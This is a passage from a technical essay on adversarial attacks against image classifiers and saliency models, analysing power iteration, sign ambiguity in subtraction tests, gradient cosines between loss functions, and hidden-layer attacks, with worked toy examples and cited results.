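They set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), the first version of the method, already contained this procedure.

Miyato and colleagues were surprised that a single round of power iteration was enough for good results. One round may be enough because, with ten classes, the Fisher matrix has at most nine directions with a non-zero eigenvalue, however many pixels the image has. One multiplication therefore removes every part of the random start that lies outside the span of those directions.

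The starting vector also determines the sign. Since $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, multiplying by it never flips the sign of the component along $u$. A starting vector with a positive component along $u$ therefore converges to $u$, and one with a negative component converges to $-u$. The two outcomes are equally likely for a random starting vector.

This doesn't matter for training, because reducing the curvature along $u$ makes the output steadier in both directions. The choice of axis does affect test error. Using only 4,000 labelled examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for training with purely random perturbations.

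The same difficulty arises with speech and cosine distance. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) perturbs speech and measures the angle between a network's speaker vectors. This distance also reaches its minimum, zero, at the clean input. To get around this, the paper again uses power iteration from a random start.

### Choosing the sign

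For an attack on a classifier, the sign does matter. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use power iteration to find the dominant eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, which is derived from KL divergence. They note that this eigenvector defines a line but not which way to move along it, so they also require the perturbation to raise the ordinary label loss. Their algorithm evaluates that loss on the perturbed picture and flips the perturbation if the loss has not risen.

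Wei and colleagues use the same eigenvector to generate training examples but give no rule for choosing its sign. Their formula adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of each entry, so whether it adds the perturbation or its negative depends on which eigenvector the software returns.

Their other method maximises the sum of the two kinds of loss, cross-entropy and KL, starting from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. This close to the clean picture, KL has almost no gradient, so cross-entropy normally sets the direction. In the two-class example, KL would set it only if the starting noise cut the wrong class's probability to less than half its clean value, and such faint noise is unlikely to do that.

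The missing rule seems to have done little harm in training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the eigenvector method reached 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and the combined loss reached 70.15%. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of attack steps, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Two runs of the same attack

A two-pixel example shows what an arbitrary sign does to a subtraction test. Let

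$$H = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4d_1^2 + d_2^2\right).$$

The network is most sensitive to the first pixel. If an attack climbs the gradient with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the first entry of the perturbation by 1.4 and the second by 1.1. Starting from noise of $(0.01, 0.01)$, ten steps lead to about $(0.289, 0.026)$. Starting from $(-0.01, 0.01)$, they lead to about $(-0.289, 0.026)$. With more steps and a size limit of 1, the two runs end near $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$.

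Each of these does damage of 2. Subtracting one from the other gives $(2, 0)$, which does damage of 8. If both runs had ended at $(1, 0)$, subtraction would have cancelled the attack completely. The table adds a case in which the second perturbation uses the other pixel. Every perturbation in the table does damage of 2 by itself.

| $a$ | $b$ | Damage of $a-b$ | Damage of $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
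| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −2) | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows come from the same attack, with the same loss and weakness. If each sign is equally likely, subtraction gives an average damage of 4 over many pictures, twice the damage of $a$ alone. The last two rows involve two unrelated weaknesses, and their average damage is also 4. An experimenter who reports only the average after subtraction can't tell these situations apart.

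Two perturbations can therefore fail to cancel even when their losses exploit the same weakness. To check whether they do, one can test both $a-b$ and $a+b$ on each picture and keep the smaller damage, which is 0 in the first two rows and 4 in the last two. Starting both attacks from the same noise also helps, because two losses with the same dominant axis then push the picture to the same side along it. The sign ambiguity also affects defences that compute a counter-perturbation from a distance loss.

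### L1 and NSS

The argument so far assumes a smooth loss with its minimum at the clean output. Two of the four measures in the saliency experiment don't fit this description.

The L1 loss has its minimum at $d = 0$, but with a kink instead of a smooth bottom. To first order it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Jd$, so it grows in proportion to the size of $d$, not to its square. The gradient is undefined at exactly zero, where common software returns zero, but it has its full strength after the slightest nudge. The sign is still arbitrary, because $Jd$ and $-Jd$ have the same absolute values. If $J$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, which gives the $H$ above, then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ each have an L1 loss of 2. Their difference has an L1 loss of 4, which is twice that of either perturbation, whereas the quadratic loss of the difference is four times as large.

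Concentrating the prediction on the fixation points can raise NSS above its clean value, so the clean map is generally not a maximum or minimum of NSS, and the gradient there is not zero. In this respect NSS resembles a label loss, with the fixations as the label.

In Borji and colleagues' convergence curves for untargeted attacks, the KL, CC and L1 losses rose quickly over the first 20 iterations, while the NSS loss fell before it rose. The NSS loss therefore did not start at its minimum. Borji and colleagues explain the dip by attention moving first from secondary regions to the most salient one.

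That explanation is incomplete, because a small enough step up the gradient should never lower the loss. Either the steps were too large for the local slope to predict the change in loss reliably, or they did not follow the gradient. The min-max scaling, as printed, would cause a brightness offset, which fits the second possibility.

### The first step of the saliency attack

The rule printed by Borji and colleagues starts from a perturbation of exactly zero. In an untargeted attack, the loss then compares the model's response to the clean picture with itself, so the gradients of KL and CC are zero, whether the loss uses the output or a hidden layer. The rule adds $10^{-8}$ to the denominator when scaling the gradient. This avoids dividing by zero but leaves the gradient at zero, so an attack that follows the rule as printed never changes the picture.

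The rising loss curves show that it did move, but the paper does not describe how it took the first step. Rounding errors may have been enough, since the scaling stretches any gradient with a range well above $10^{-8}$ to nearly the full interval from 0 to 1. The small constant in the KL formula could also leave a slight gradient at the clean map, or the code may have added unreported starting noise.

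Fresh noise in every run would make the signs in the subtraction test random. A leftover gradient from the KL formula would be the same in every run, so it would fix the sign for that loss. The brightness offset, if it existed, would also make the signs more likely to agree, because every untargeted run would begin by brightening the picture and would tend to leave the flat point on the same side.

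The results suggest that the signs were not random. Random signs should have produced little cancellation on average between untargeted pairs, even when both perturbations exploited the same weakness. But the output-space KL and CC perturbations weakened most of the others. Unless this was unspecific damage, which noise can also cause, the signs must have agreed more often than not.

The sign argument also bears on the asymmetry between output-space and feature-space attacks. Let $a$ be an untargeted attack on the output and $b$ one on a hidden layer. Subtracting one from the other leaves either $a-b$ or its negative, $b-a$. To second order, both should move the output equally far from its clean value. If one subtraction looks like a success and the other like a failure, the feature-space attack may have done more damage on its own, so that the same final damage is an improvement only over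 that attack. The perturbations may also have been too large for the quadratic rule to hold. Reporting the damage from each attack alone alongside the damage after subtraction would help distinguish these explanations.

Targeted distance losses generally fix the sign of a perturbation. They measure the distance to a guide image's map. Because this map differs from the clean map, the loss starts well above its minimum and generally has a non-zero gradient. For a small perturbation, one sign moves the output towards the guide and the other moves it away, just as with a label loss. Two targeted attacks with the same guide should therefore push the output in the same direction, even if their pixel patterns differ.

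An arbitrary sign should therefore have made cancellation harder for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. Borji and colleagues found the opposite. Something else must explain the targeted results, perhaps how much the perturbations from different losses have in common.

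## How alike the perturbations from different loss functions are

If two perturbations have the same length, the cosine $c$ of the angle between them determines how much pixel change is left after subtracting one from the other:

$$\|a-b\|=\|a\|\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

At $c=1$, subtracting $b$ from $a$ leaves nothing, and at $c=0.9$ it leaves about 45% of the original length. Below $c=0.5$ the difference is longer than $a$, so subtracting $b$ moves the picture further from the original. Two targeted attacks with the same guide generally agree on the sign, but this doesn't guarantee a high cosine.

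### A four-pixel comparison

Suppose a saliency model outputs the map $P=(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7)$ and a targeted attack uses the guide map $G=(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The attack has to move attention from the last pixel to the first. The table gives the gradient of three losses with respect to $P$. Because $P$ always sums to 1, it can't rise at every pixel at once, so the mean of each gradient has no effect and the last column subtracts it.

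| Loss | Gradient | Gradient without its mean |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of $P$ from $G$ | (−7, −1, −1, −0.14) | (−4.71, 1.29, 1.29, 2.14) |
| −CC | (−1.48, 0.74, 0.74, 0) | (−1.48, 0.74, 0.74, 0) |
| L1 | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |

The attack steps against the gradient, so with any of these losses it brightens the first map pixel. With CC it also darkens the two middle pixels, with L1 only the last one, and with KL all three others. The cosines are 0.89 for KL and CC, 0.88 for KL and L1, and 0.58 for CC and L1.

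In the targeted experiment by Borji and colleagues, only KL and CC noticeably weakened each other. If similarity at the output determined which perturbations cancel, KL and L1 should have cancelled almost as well. Although the example covers only one map, nothing in it explains why L1 would behave so differently.

What it leaves out is the network. For losses with output gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the Jacobian $J$ turns these into pixel gradients whose cosine is

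$$\frac{g_1^{\top}JJ^{\top}g_2}{\|J^{\top}g_1\|\,\|J^{\top}g_2\|}.$$

This generally differs from the cosine at the output, unless the network is equally sensitive in every output direction. In a toy network, each picture pixel controls one map pixel, and the map then shifts uniformly to keep its sum at 1. The next table is for a version of this network in which some picture pixels are ten times as influential as the rest.

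| More influential pixels | KL and CC | KL and L1 | CC and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Middle two | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Last | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The output gradients are the same in every row. When the middle pixels are influential, only KL and CC are close, as in the saliency experiment. When the last pixel is influential, KL is close to L1 and far from CC. Nobody has published the corresponding cosines for GazeGAN, so the table shows only that the Jacobian could produce the observed pattern.

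Borji and colleagues report that targeted perturbations made with the same loss at different layers had different patterns but moved the prediction towards the guide in similar ways.

### Cross-entropy and score losses at equal step size

For classifiers, Ozbulak and colleagues compared the losses used in three targeted attacks. The first attack follows the cross-entropy gradient, and the second, the iterative sign method, keeps only the sign of that gradient. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, raises the target class's score relative to the strongest other class. They also compared these with a loss that simply raises the target class's score. They made 1,000 adversarial examples with each loss, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network.

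They first multiplied every gradient by the same constant, as most experimenters do. They then rescaled every step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to 5. The table gives the average number of steps needed to change the prediction.

| Step direction | Same multiplier | Same step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target score | 134 | 80 |
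| Target score against the strongest other | 126 | 95 |

The sign method is considered fast because it takes larger steps. With steps of equal size, plain cross-entropy was the fastest, although the number of steps varied widely, with standard deviations of 28 to 52.

The gradient directions are more alike than these speeds suggest. While the network is still confident in the original class $r$, the cross-entropy gradient for target $c$ is approximately $\nabla z_r-\nabla z_c$. A step against this gradient raises the score of $c$ and lowers that of $r$. The Carlini–Wagner loss has the same direction at this stage because $r$ is the highest-scoring class other than $c$. Its slower progress may come from the implementation, which weights the two score gradients separately to maintain a gap of 20 points between the scores.

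Raising only the target's score leaves out half of the cross-entropy direction. If the two score gradients were equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the target-only direction and the cross-entropy direction would be 0.71. This value is an illustration, since Ozbulak and colleagues measured speed and size but not angles.

The attacks diverge later. Once no class has a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy gradient depends on all the classes and shrinks towards zero, while the score losses keep a usable gradient and can push the target's score much higher. Subtracting a cross-entropy perturbation from a score-loss perturbation could then leave a large remainder, even if both started in the same direction.

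### The cost of keeping only the sign

The sign step spends as much of the perturbation on pixels with almost no influence on the loss as on the others. For a gradient $g$ with $n$ entries, the cosine between $g$ and its sign pattern is

$$c=\frac{\sum_i|g_i|}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

This is about 0.80 if the entries follow a normal distribution, and only about 0.1 if 1% of the pixels account for nearly all of the gradient.

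To first order, a step along the full gradient makes $1/c^2$ times as much progress as a step along its sign with the same sum of absolute pixel changes. The ratio of 116 to 55 steps would correspond to $c\approx0.69$. This estimate is rough because the gradient changes from step to step.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the size of a step, so the sign method is slow only under some size limits. At equal L2 size, the full gradient's advantage falls to $1/c$, or about 1.45. At equal L-infinity size, the sign step is the best possible step to first order.

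Taking the sign of each gradient entry also makes two attacks less alike. If the entries of two gradients are jointly normal with cosine $\rho$, the cosine between their sign patterns is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. A cosine of 0.9 falls to 0.71, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.33.

Measurements by Morimoto and colleagues fit this picture. Their counter-perturbation is a second attack, and they compared its reverse with the first perturbation, so a high cosine means the two perturbations point in nearly opposite directions. DeepFool, one of their attacks, repeatedly steps straight towards the nearest estimated class boundary. Each cosine in the table is an average over 1,000 images.

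| First attack | Second attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign | Iterative sign | 0.833 | 0.619 |
| Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | 0.978 | 0.842 |
| Iterative sign | DeepFool | 0.585 | 0.500 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Iterative sign | 0.568 | 0.476 |

Perturbations from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are more alike than the sign method's perturbations are to each other. Both algorithms use differences between class scores and neither takes signs, so the table can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the step rule. The step rule is the more likely cause, because near a boundary where only two classes have much probability, the cross-entropy gradient also points along the gradient of the difference between their scores.

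Attacks that don't follow the gradient in this way produced perturbations much less similar to the second attack's. On ImageNet, the cosines ranged from 0.001 to 0.029 for two methods that change a few pixels at a time and one that uses only the predicted label, compared with about 0.0026 by chance.

Even so, the second attack restored the right label in over 90% of cases for every combination of untargeted attack and dataset, and it changed the pixels very little. On ImageNet, the first DeepFool attack had an average L2 size of 0.145, and a second DeepFool attack added only about 0.0004, or 0.3% as much. The image kept nearly all of the original perturbation, so a high cosine doesn't imply that the second perturbation removed the first.

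### Likeness changes during an attack

The cosine between two losses' gradients may differ between a clean image and an attacked one. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured this for an attacker who wants to make the classifier err while keeping down RT, a score that a detector computes from inconsistencies between the network's layers. On 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the gradients for these two goals had a median cosine of −0.031. On 1,000 images that PGD had successfully attacked, the median was −0.762, and 99.8% of the cosines were negative.

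By then the two goals conflict, and the perturbations from the two losses partly cancel when added. To first order, adding two steps of equal length with a cosine of −0.762 leaves only 24% of the progress that each step alone would have made toward its own goal.

The near-zero median on clean images is also misleading, because many individual images had clearly aligned or opposed gradients. The middle half of the cosines ranged from −0.236 to 0.191, whereas chance would give a magnitude of about 0.018 in an image of 3,072 values.

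*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which compares defended models, raises another problem with cosines. A cosine over the full gradient counts every pixel as active, although these defences suppress many of the less sensitive regions. Two losses could have very similar gradients where the network is sensitive and still have only a modest cosine overall.

### One perturbation for eight losses

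Another way to compare losses, besides measuring angles, is to test whether a single perturbation does well on several of them at once. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) optimised small sets of perturbations for eight losses together, using 17 classifiers from a robustness benchmark (12 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet). They counted a perturbation as effective on a loss if, after rescaling, it reached more than 75% of the best value in its set. By this standard, 61.3% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet were effective on all eight losses.

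The remaining examples fell into recurring groups. The most common group worked for six losses, including cross-entropy and the margin between scores, and the next most common worked for the other two. This may be because those two are the only losses whose printed formulas don't contain the correct label. They reward an attack for spreading the probability evenly over the classes, whichever class is correct.

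Running eight separate attacks, one for each loss, and keeping the best result raised the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points over a cross-entropy attack. The attacks therefore seem to succeed on mostly the same pictures, whichever loss they use.

Neither result shows that separately computed perturbations look alike. A perturbation that works for every loss can exist without any single-loss attack finding it, and two quite different perturbations can make a classifier mislabel the same picture. All eight losses also depend on the class scores, so the result may not extend to losses on saliency maps.

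### Identifying the attack from the picture

If different attacks produced nearly the same perturbation, nobody could tell which attack had made a given image. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort images into six classes: clean, PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini–Wagner with different size limits, and a patch attack confined to a small square. They attacked four different classifiers to make the adversarial images.

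| Input to the identifying network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Attacked image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Attacked image and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |

Guessing would give about 17%. In practice only the attacked image is available, so Souri and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image from it. They subtracted the reconstruction from the attacked image to get the estimated perturbation in the last row.

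The traces are clearly real, but they don't come only from the loss. The attacks also differed in their size limits, step rules and the area they covered. The L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner, which has the same kind of size limit as PGD, was the hardest to identify on CIFAR-10, at 71.6% even with the true perturbation, compared with 99.9% for PGD.

Other studies recovered more than the algorithm. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, identified attack parameters from pixel statistics. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, identified both the algorithm and its parameters with 85.05% accuracy, using a fingerprint based on JPEG compression. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) also identified the model the attacker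 had used. A perturbation therefore carries traces of the attack's parameters and the network as well as the loss.

Ozbulak and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss better, because all their perturbations came from one network and the same set of images. They trained separate networks to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. AlexNet reached 59% accuracy for cross-entropy perturbations, but 94% for those that raise the target's score. The loss evidently affects how easily another network can detect an attack, though part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations.

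### A shared part under the noise

Identifying which attack made a perturbation requires a consistent difference between attacks, but that difference can be small. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) looked for what the attacks have in common. The researchers attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with the iterative sign method, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. For each photograph and algorithm, they made ten perturbations on each of 270 networks, adding slightly different random noise to the photograph each time, and averaged all 2,700 perturbations.

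The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks contained recognisable objects with reversed brightness, such as the outline of a shark. Adding such a perturbation lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. People who saw only the averages from the sign method chose the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Averaging also made the three algorithms more alike. Menn and colleagues computed the cosines only within the outline of the object.

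| Source of each perturbation | Perturbations averaged | Cosine between algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.13–0.31 |
| 270 networks | 270 | 0.40–0.58 |
| 270 networks, ten noisy copies each | 2,700 | 0.43–0.64 |

Most of the increase comes from averaging over networks, and the noisy copies add little.

A simple model reconciles this with the identification results. Suppose each perturbation is the sum of a part $s$ that all algorithms share, a part $w$ that belongs to the algorithm and a part $u$ that belongs to the network, all at right angles to one another. Averaging over $m$ networks divides the squared length of $u$ by $m$, so the cosine between two algorithms is

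$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|w\|^2+\|u\|^2/m}.$$

Without $w$, averaging over 270 networks would raise the cosine from 0.2 to 0.99. The measured values stayed below 0.6, so some difference between the algorithms must remain after averaging. A cosine of 0.2 for one network and 0.5 for 270 would mean that $s$ and $w$ each make up about a fifth of the squared length, and $u$ the remaining three fifths. An identifying network can learn to recognise $w$ even though $u$ hides most of what the algorithms share.

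These fractions are rough, and the fifth for $s$ is probably an upper limit. In the single-network case, every algorithm attacked the same ResNet-50, so their perturbations may also have shared some of the part specific to that network.

Under this model, subtracting one algorithm's perturbation from another's removes $s$ but leaves the unshared parts of both. With a cosine of 0.2, the remainder is 1.26 times as long as the original perturbation. Subtracting a fifth of $b$, which is the best multiple, would still leave 98% of the length. Subtraction can restore very little of the original picture unless the two perturbations are much more alike than these.

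The component $u$ can still change the output of the network that produced it, because it is not noise to that network. Menn and colleagues set every perturbation to ±0.02 per pixel value and tested four networks. Random changes of that size did no harm on average. A perturbation that the sign method made on ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy from 83.0% to 0%, but left the other three at 58.5% to 67.5%. The averaged perturbation reduced all four to between 10.5% and 16.5%. The shared part is thus enough to make all four networks misclassify most images, while the part that averaging removes strengthens an attack on the network it came from.

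On the network used to produce both attacks, subtraction can still cancel equal shifts in the scores, but the large pixel differences that remain may cause errors that the first-order rule doesn't predict. On other networks, where $u$ acts more like noise, removing $s$ should weaken the attack more reliably. This prediction remains untested because Menn and colleagues measured only the perturbations' similarity and the attacks' strength.

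Perturbations from targeted attacks may be even less alike. Menn and colleagues found that when the target is very different from the original, as when a car has to become a snake, perturbations for different networks make the change in different ways, and their features tend to cancel when averaged. Changing a hen into a cock gives more consistent results, such as a larger and redder crest. Different losses may likewise produce different perturbations that reach the same guide map, which would help explain why most of the targeted pairs in the saliency experiment did not cancel. The evidence for this is indirect because Menn and colleagues varied the network, whereas Borji and colleagues varied the loss.

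## How attacks on the output and attacks on hidden layers are related

Borji and colleagues varied the layer as well as the loss. They found that untargeted perturbations computed on the output weakened attacks computed on a hidden layer, but hidden-layer perturbations hardly weakened attacks on the output. The two kinds of perturbation are still related, because the gradients of both attacks reach the pixels through the same early layers. How closely they are related depends on what the later layers do with the features.

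### Two meanings of "feature space"

A feature-space attack, as defined here, computes its loss on a hidden layer and then makes a small change to the pixels. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, use the name for something else. Their attack changes the hidden activations themselves, and a trained decoder turns the result back into a picture. Within each channel of activations $B$, it replaces only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

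$$B' = \sigma'\,\frac{B-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'.$$

In style transfer research, these two numbers represent the style of a picture. The attack preserves the pattern within the channel, so the object keeps its shape while its colours or outlines shift. The pixel changes are much larger than in ordinary attacks, but they look natural. On ImageNet, the attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained to withstand pixel attacks to 1.25%.

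One could also subtract two such changes, but the first-order rule is of little use for changes this large. Everything below concerns small pixel changes computed from a hidden-layer loss.

### The chain rule through a hidden layer

A hidden layer splits the network into two parts. The early part, with Jacobian $J_1$, turns the picture into features, and the late part, with Jacobian $J_2$, turns the features into the output. A small pixel change $d$ shifts the features by $J_1d$ and the output by $J_2J_1d$.

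An output-space attack follows the gradient

$$J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}g,$$

where $g$ measures how the loss changes with each output. A feature-space attack follows

$$J_1^{\top}h,$$

where $h$ measures how the hidden-layer loss changes with each feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, write out the first product for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, $J_2$ is a product of weight matrices and masks that record which units are active. It changes whenever the perturbation switches a unit on or off.

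Both gradients are weighted sums of the rows of $J_1$, so they are orthogonal to any pixel change that $J_1$ maps to zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that a layer maps to zero and called them harmless. In their CIFAR-10 test, harmless perturbations moved the network's outputs by about $4\times10^{-15}$, which is rounding error, while PGD perturbations of the same size moved them by 6.2. At 32 times that size, Gaussian noise moved the outputs by 5.0, and harmless perturbations moved them by about $9\times10^{-15}$.

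The sign step loses this property. If $J_1$ has the single row $(3, 1)$, every gradient is a multiple of $(3, 1)$, but the sign pattern of $(3, 1)$ is $(1, 1)$. A fifth of the squared length of $(1, 1)$ lies along $(1, -3)$, a direction that has no effect on the feature. Two sign-method perturbations can therefore differ in pixels that affect neither attack.

The two gradients differ only in the vector that $J_1^{\top}$ multiplies. An output-space attack uses $J_2^{\top}g$, so it weights each feature by its influence on the loss. A feature-space attack uses $h$, which may put most of its weight on features with no influence on the output. As with pixels, if a layer has more values than there are class scores, those values can change in many directions without affecting any score to first order.

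Chen and colleagues prove an exact version for two linear layers. A pixel change is harmless if the first layer maps it to zero, or if the second layer maps the resulting feature change to zero. Assuming the weight matrices have full rank, the second case adds no further harmless changes when the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, but it matters when the hidden layer is wide.

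If two perturbations cancel in the pixels, they also cancel in the hidden layer, and if they cancel in the hidden layer, they also cancel in the output. Neither implication holds in reverse, so subtracting a perturbation can restore a classifier's scores while leaving its hidden features badly disturbed.

### Features that overlap

An attack on features that have no influence on the output can still change the output. The attack moves the pixels by $J_1^{\top}h$, which shifts the features by $J_1J_1^{\top}h$ rather than by $h$. If two features respond to some of the same pixels, an attack on one also shifts the other.

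If an output depends only on feature 1 and an attack targets only feature 2, the attack moves the output $\cos\theta$ times as far as the best attack of the same L2 size, which targets feature 1. Here $\theta$ is the angle between the corresponding rows of $J_1$. At 60° the attack moves the output half as far as the best attack, and at 90° it doesn't move the output at all.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that such overlap is one source of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles. To study this, they built an artificial task in which each block of inputs holds evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network maps the input to a narrow layer with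 a matrix $W_e$, then computes the scores with a matrix $W_d$ whose rows are the class vectors $w_c$.

The best small perturbation for raising class $k$ above class $j$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

This is $J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}g$ for a margin loss. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is unsurprising because an attack on the scores of a linear network nearly has to follow the chain rule. The formula's more interesting implication is that the attack also changes inputs that belong to neither class, in proportion to $w_i^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$, which would be zero if every class had its own dimension.

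When class vectors overlap, attacks that seem unrelated can cancel. Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with class vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. An attack that raises class 2 above class 1 pushes the features along $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$. An attack that raises class 3 above class 4 pushes them along $(-1,0)-(0,-1)$, which is also $(-1,1)$. If the two attacks are equally strong, subtracting one from the other leaves zero. If each class had its own dimension, the two pushes would be at right angles and subtraction would cancel neither.

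Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks transferred between models in 98% of cases when the models arranged their features similarly, and in 5% when they arranged them differently. They trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores, and successful attacks on these models had the structure the theory predicts. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They did not subtract one attack from another, so the cancellation in the four-class example comes from the mathematics rather than an experiment.

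### What hidden-layer attacks optimise

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced a method that pulls the features of one picture towards those of a guide image. They showed that a picture can take on nearly the same hidden representation as a quite different guide. The Activation Attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a similar loss, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' features at one layer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits the Activation Attack as the first targeted attack that manipulates features to fool other networks.

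The Intermediate Level Attack, introduced in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019), needs no guide. It starts from a perturbation $a$ that another attack has produced and looks for a perturbation whose feature change has the largest possible projection on $v$, the feature change that $a$ causes. The size limit applies to the pixels, so the feature change can grow considerably without the perturbation becoming more visible.

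To first order, $v=J_1a$, and the new attack follows

$$J_1^{\top}v=J_1^{\top}J_1a.$$

This resembles one round of Miyato and colleagues' power iteration, with $J_1^{\top}J_1$ in place of the Hessian. It strengthens the part of $a$ to which the early layers respond most. The inner product of the result with $a$ is $\|J_1a\|^2$, which is never negative, so the new perturbation does not initially point against the old one. If the two also end up similar in size, subtracting one from the other should weaken the attack. Huang and colleagues tested transfer instead.

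The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations computed on ResNet18, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The networks scored about 95% on clean pictures. "Momentum" is the iterative sign method with a running average of past gradients added.

| Tested on | Momentum | Intermediate Level Attack based on it | Carlini–Wagner | Intermediate Level Attack based on it |
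|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 itself | 5.7% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

With momentum as the starting point, the hidden-layer attack was weaker on ResNet18 but stronger on the other three networks. This trade-off makes sense if networks share their early features but differ in how their late layers use them. It doesn't always occur, since a hidden-layer attack computed on DenseNet121 was stronger on that network too. The much larger gains over Carlini–Wagner are probably partly due to perturbation size, because Carlini–Wagner minimizes it, while the Intermediate Level Attack takes sign steps up to a fixed limit.

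The best layer for attacking ResNet18 itself was also later than the best layer for transfer. Huang and colleagues found a way to pick the transfer layer without testing other networks. For each layer they attacked, they measured the size of the feature change at every layer, divided it by the change from the original attack, and chose the latest layer at which this ratio still peaked.

Li and colleagues studied feature changes that are not exactly along $v$, using two VGG-19 networks with the same early layers and different later layers. Among feature changes with about the same projection on $v$, those that pointed further away from $v$ caused a lower loss on the second network. The loss would have stayed the same if the part perpendicular to $v$ had no effect, so that part weakened the attack. The Intermediate Level Attack produced a feature change with a cosine of about 0.90 with $v$,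 which means about 19% of its squared length was perpendicular to $v$.

Their remedy shrinks the feature change towards the clean features, then computes the ordinary classification loss. The gradient still passes through $J_2$, so the method sits between output-space and feature-space attacks. It raised the second network's loss from 4.08 to 4.54 with a smaller feature change than the Intermediate Level Attack produced.

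### Damage that the class scores do not reveal

A loss that depends only on the output scores does not reward an attack for disturbing features that do not affect those scores. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) tested this in *FDA* by reconstructing images from the hidden features of attacked images. After a PGD attack, the reconstruction still looked much like the one from the clean image, even though the classifier mislabeled the attacked image.

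Their alternative, the Feature Disruptive Attack, splits the activations at each place in each layer into those above and those below the average over channels. It then weakens the strong ones and strengthens the weak ones:

$$\log\|\text{weak activations}\|-\log\|\text{strong activations}\|.$$

The attack raises the sum of this quantity over all layers. Ganeshan and colleagues measured the result as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between clean and attacked features just before the class scores. They also tested the perturbations on a captioning system built on Inception-V3 and then trained further. The attacker had access only to the original Inception-V3. The last column gives CIDEr, a score for how well captions match those written by people.

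| Attack | Feature distance, ResNet-152 | Feature distance, Inception-V3 | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 103.2 |
| PGD away from the predicted label | 0.49 | 0.51 | 48.0 |
| PGD towards the least likely label | 0.60 | 0.49 | 47.1 |
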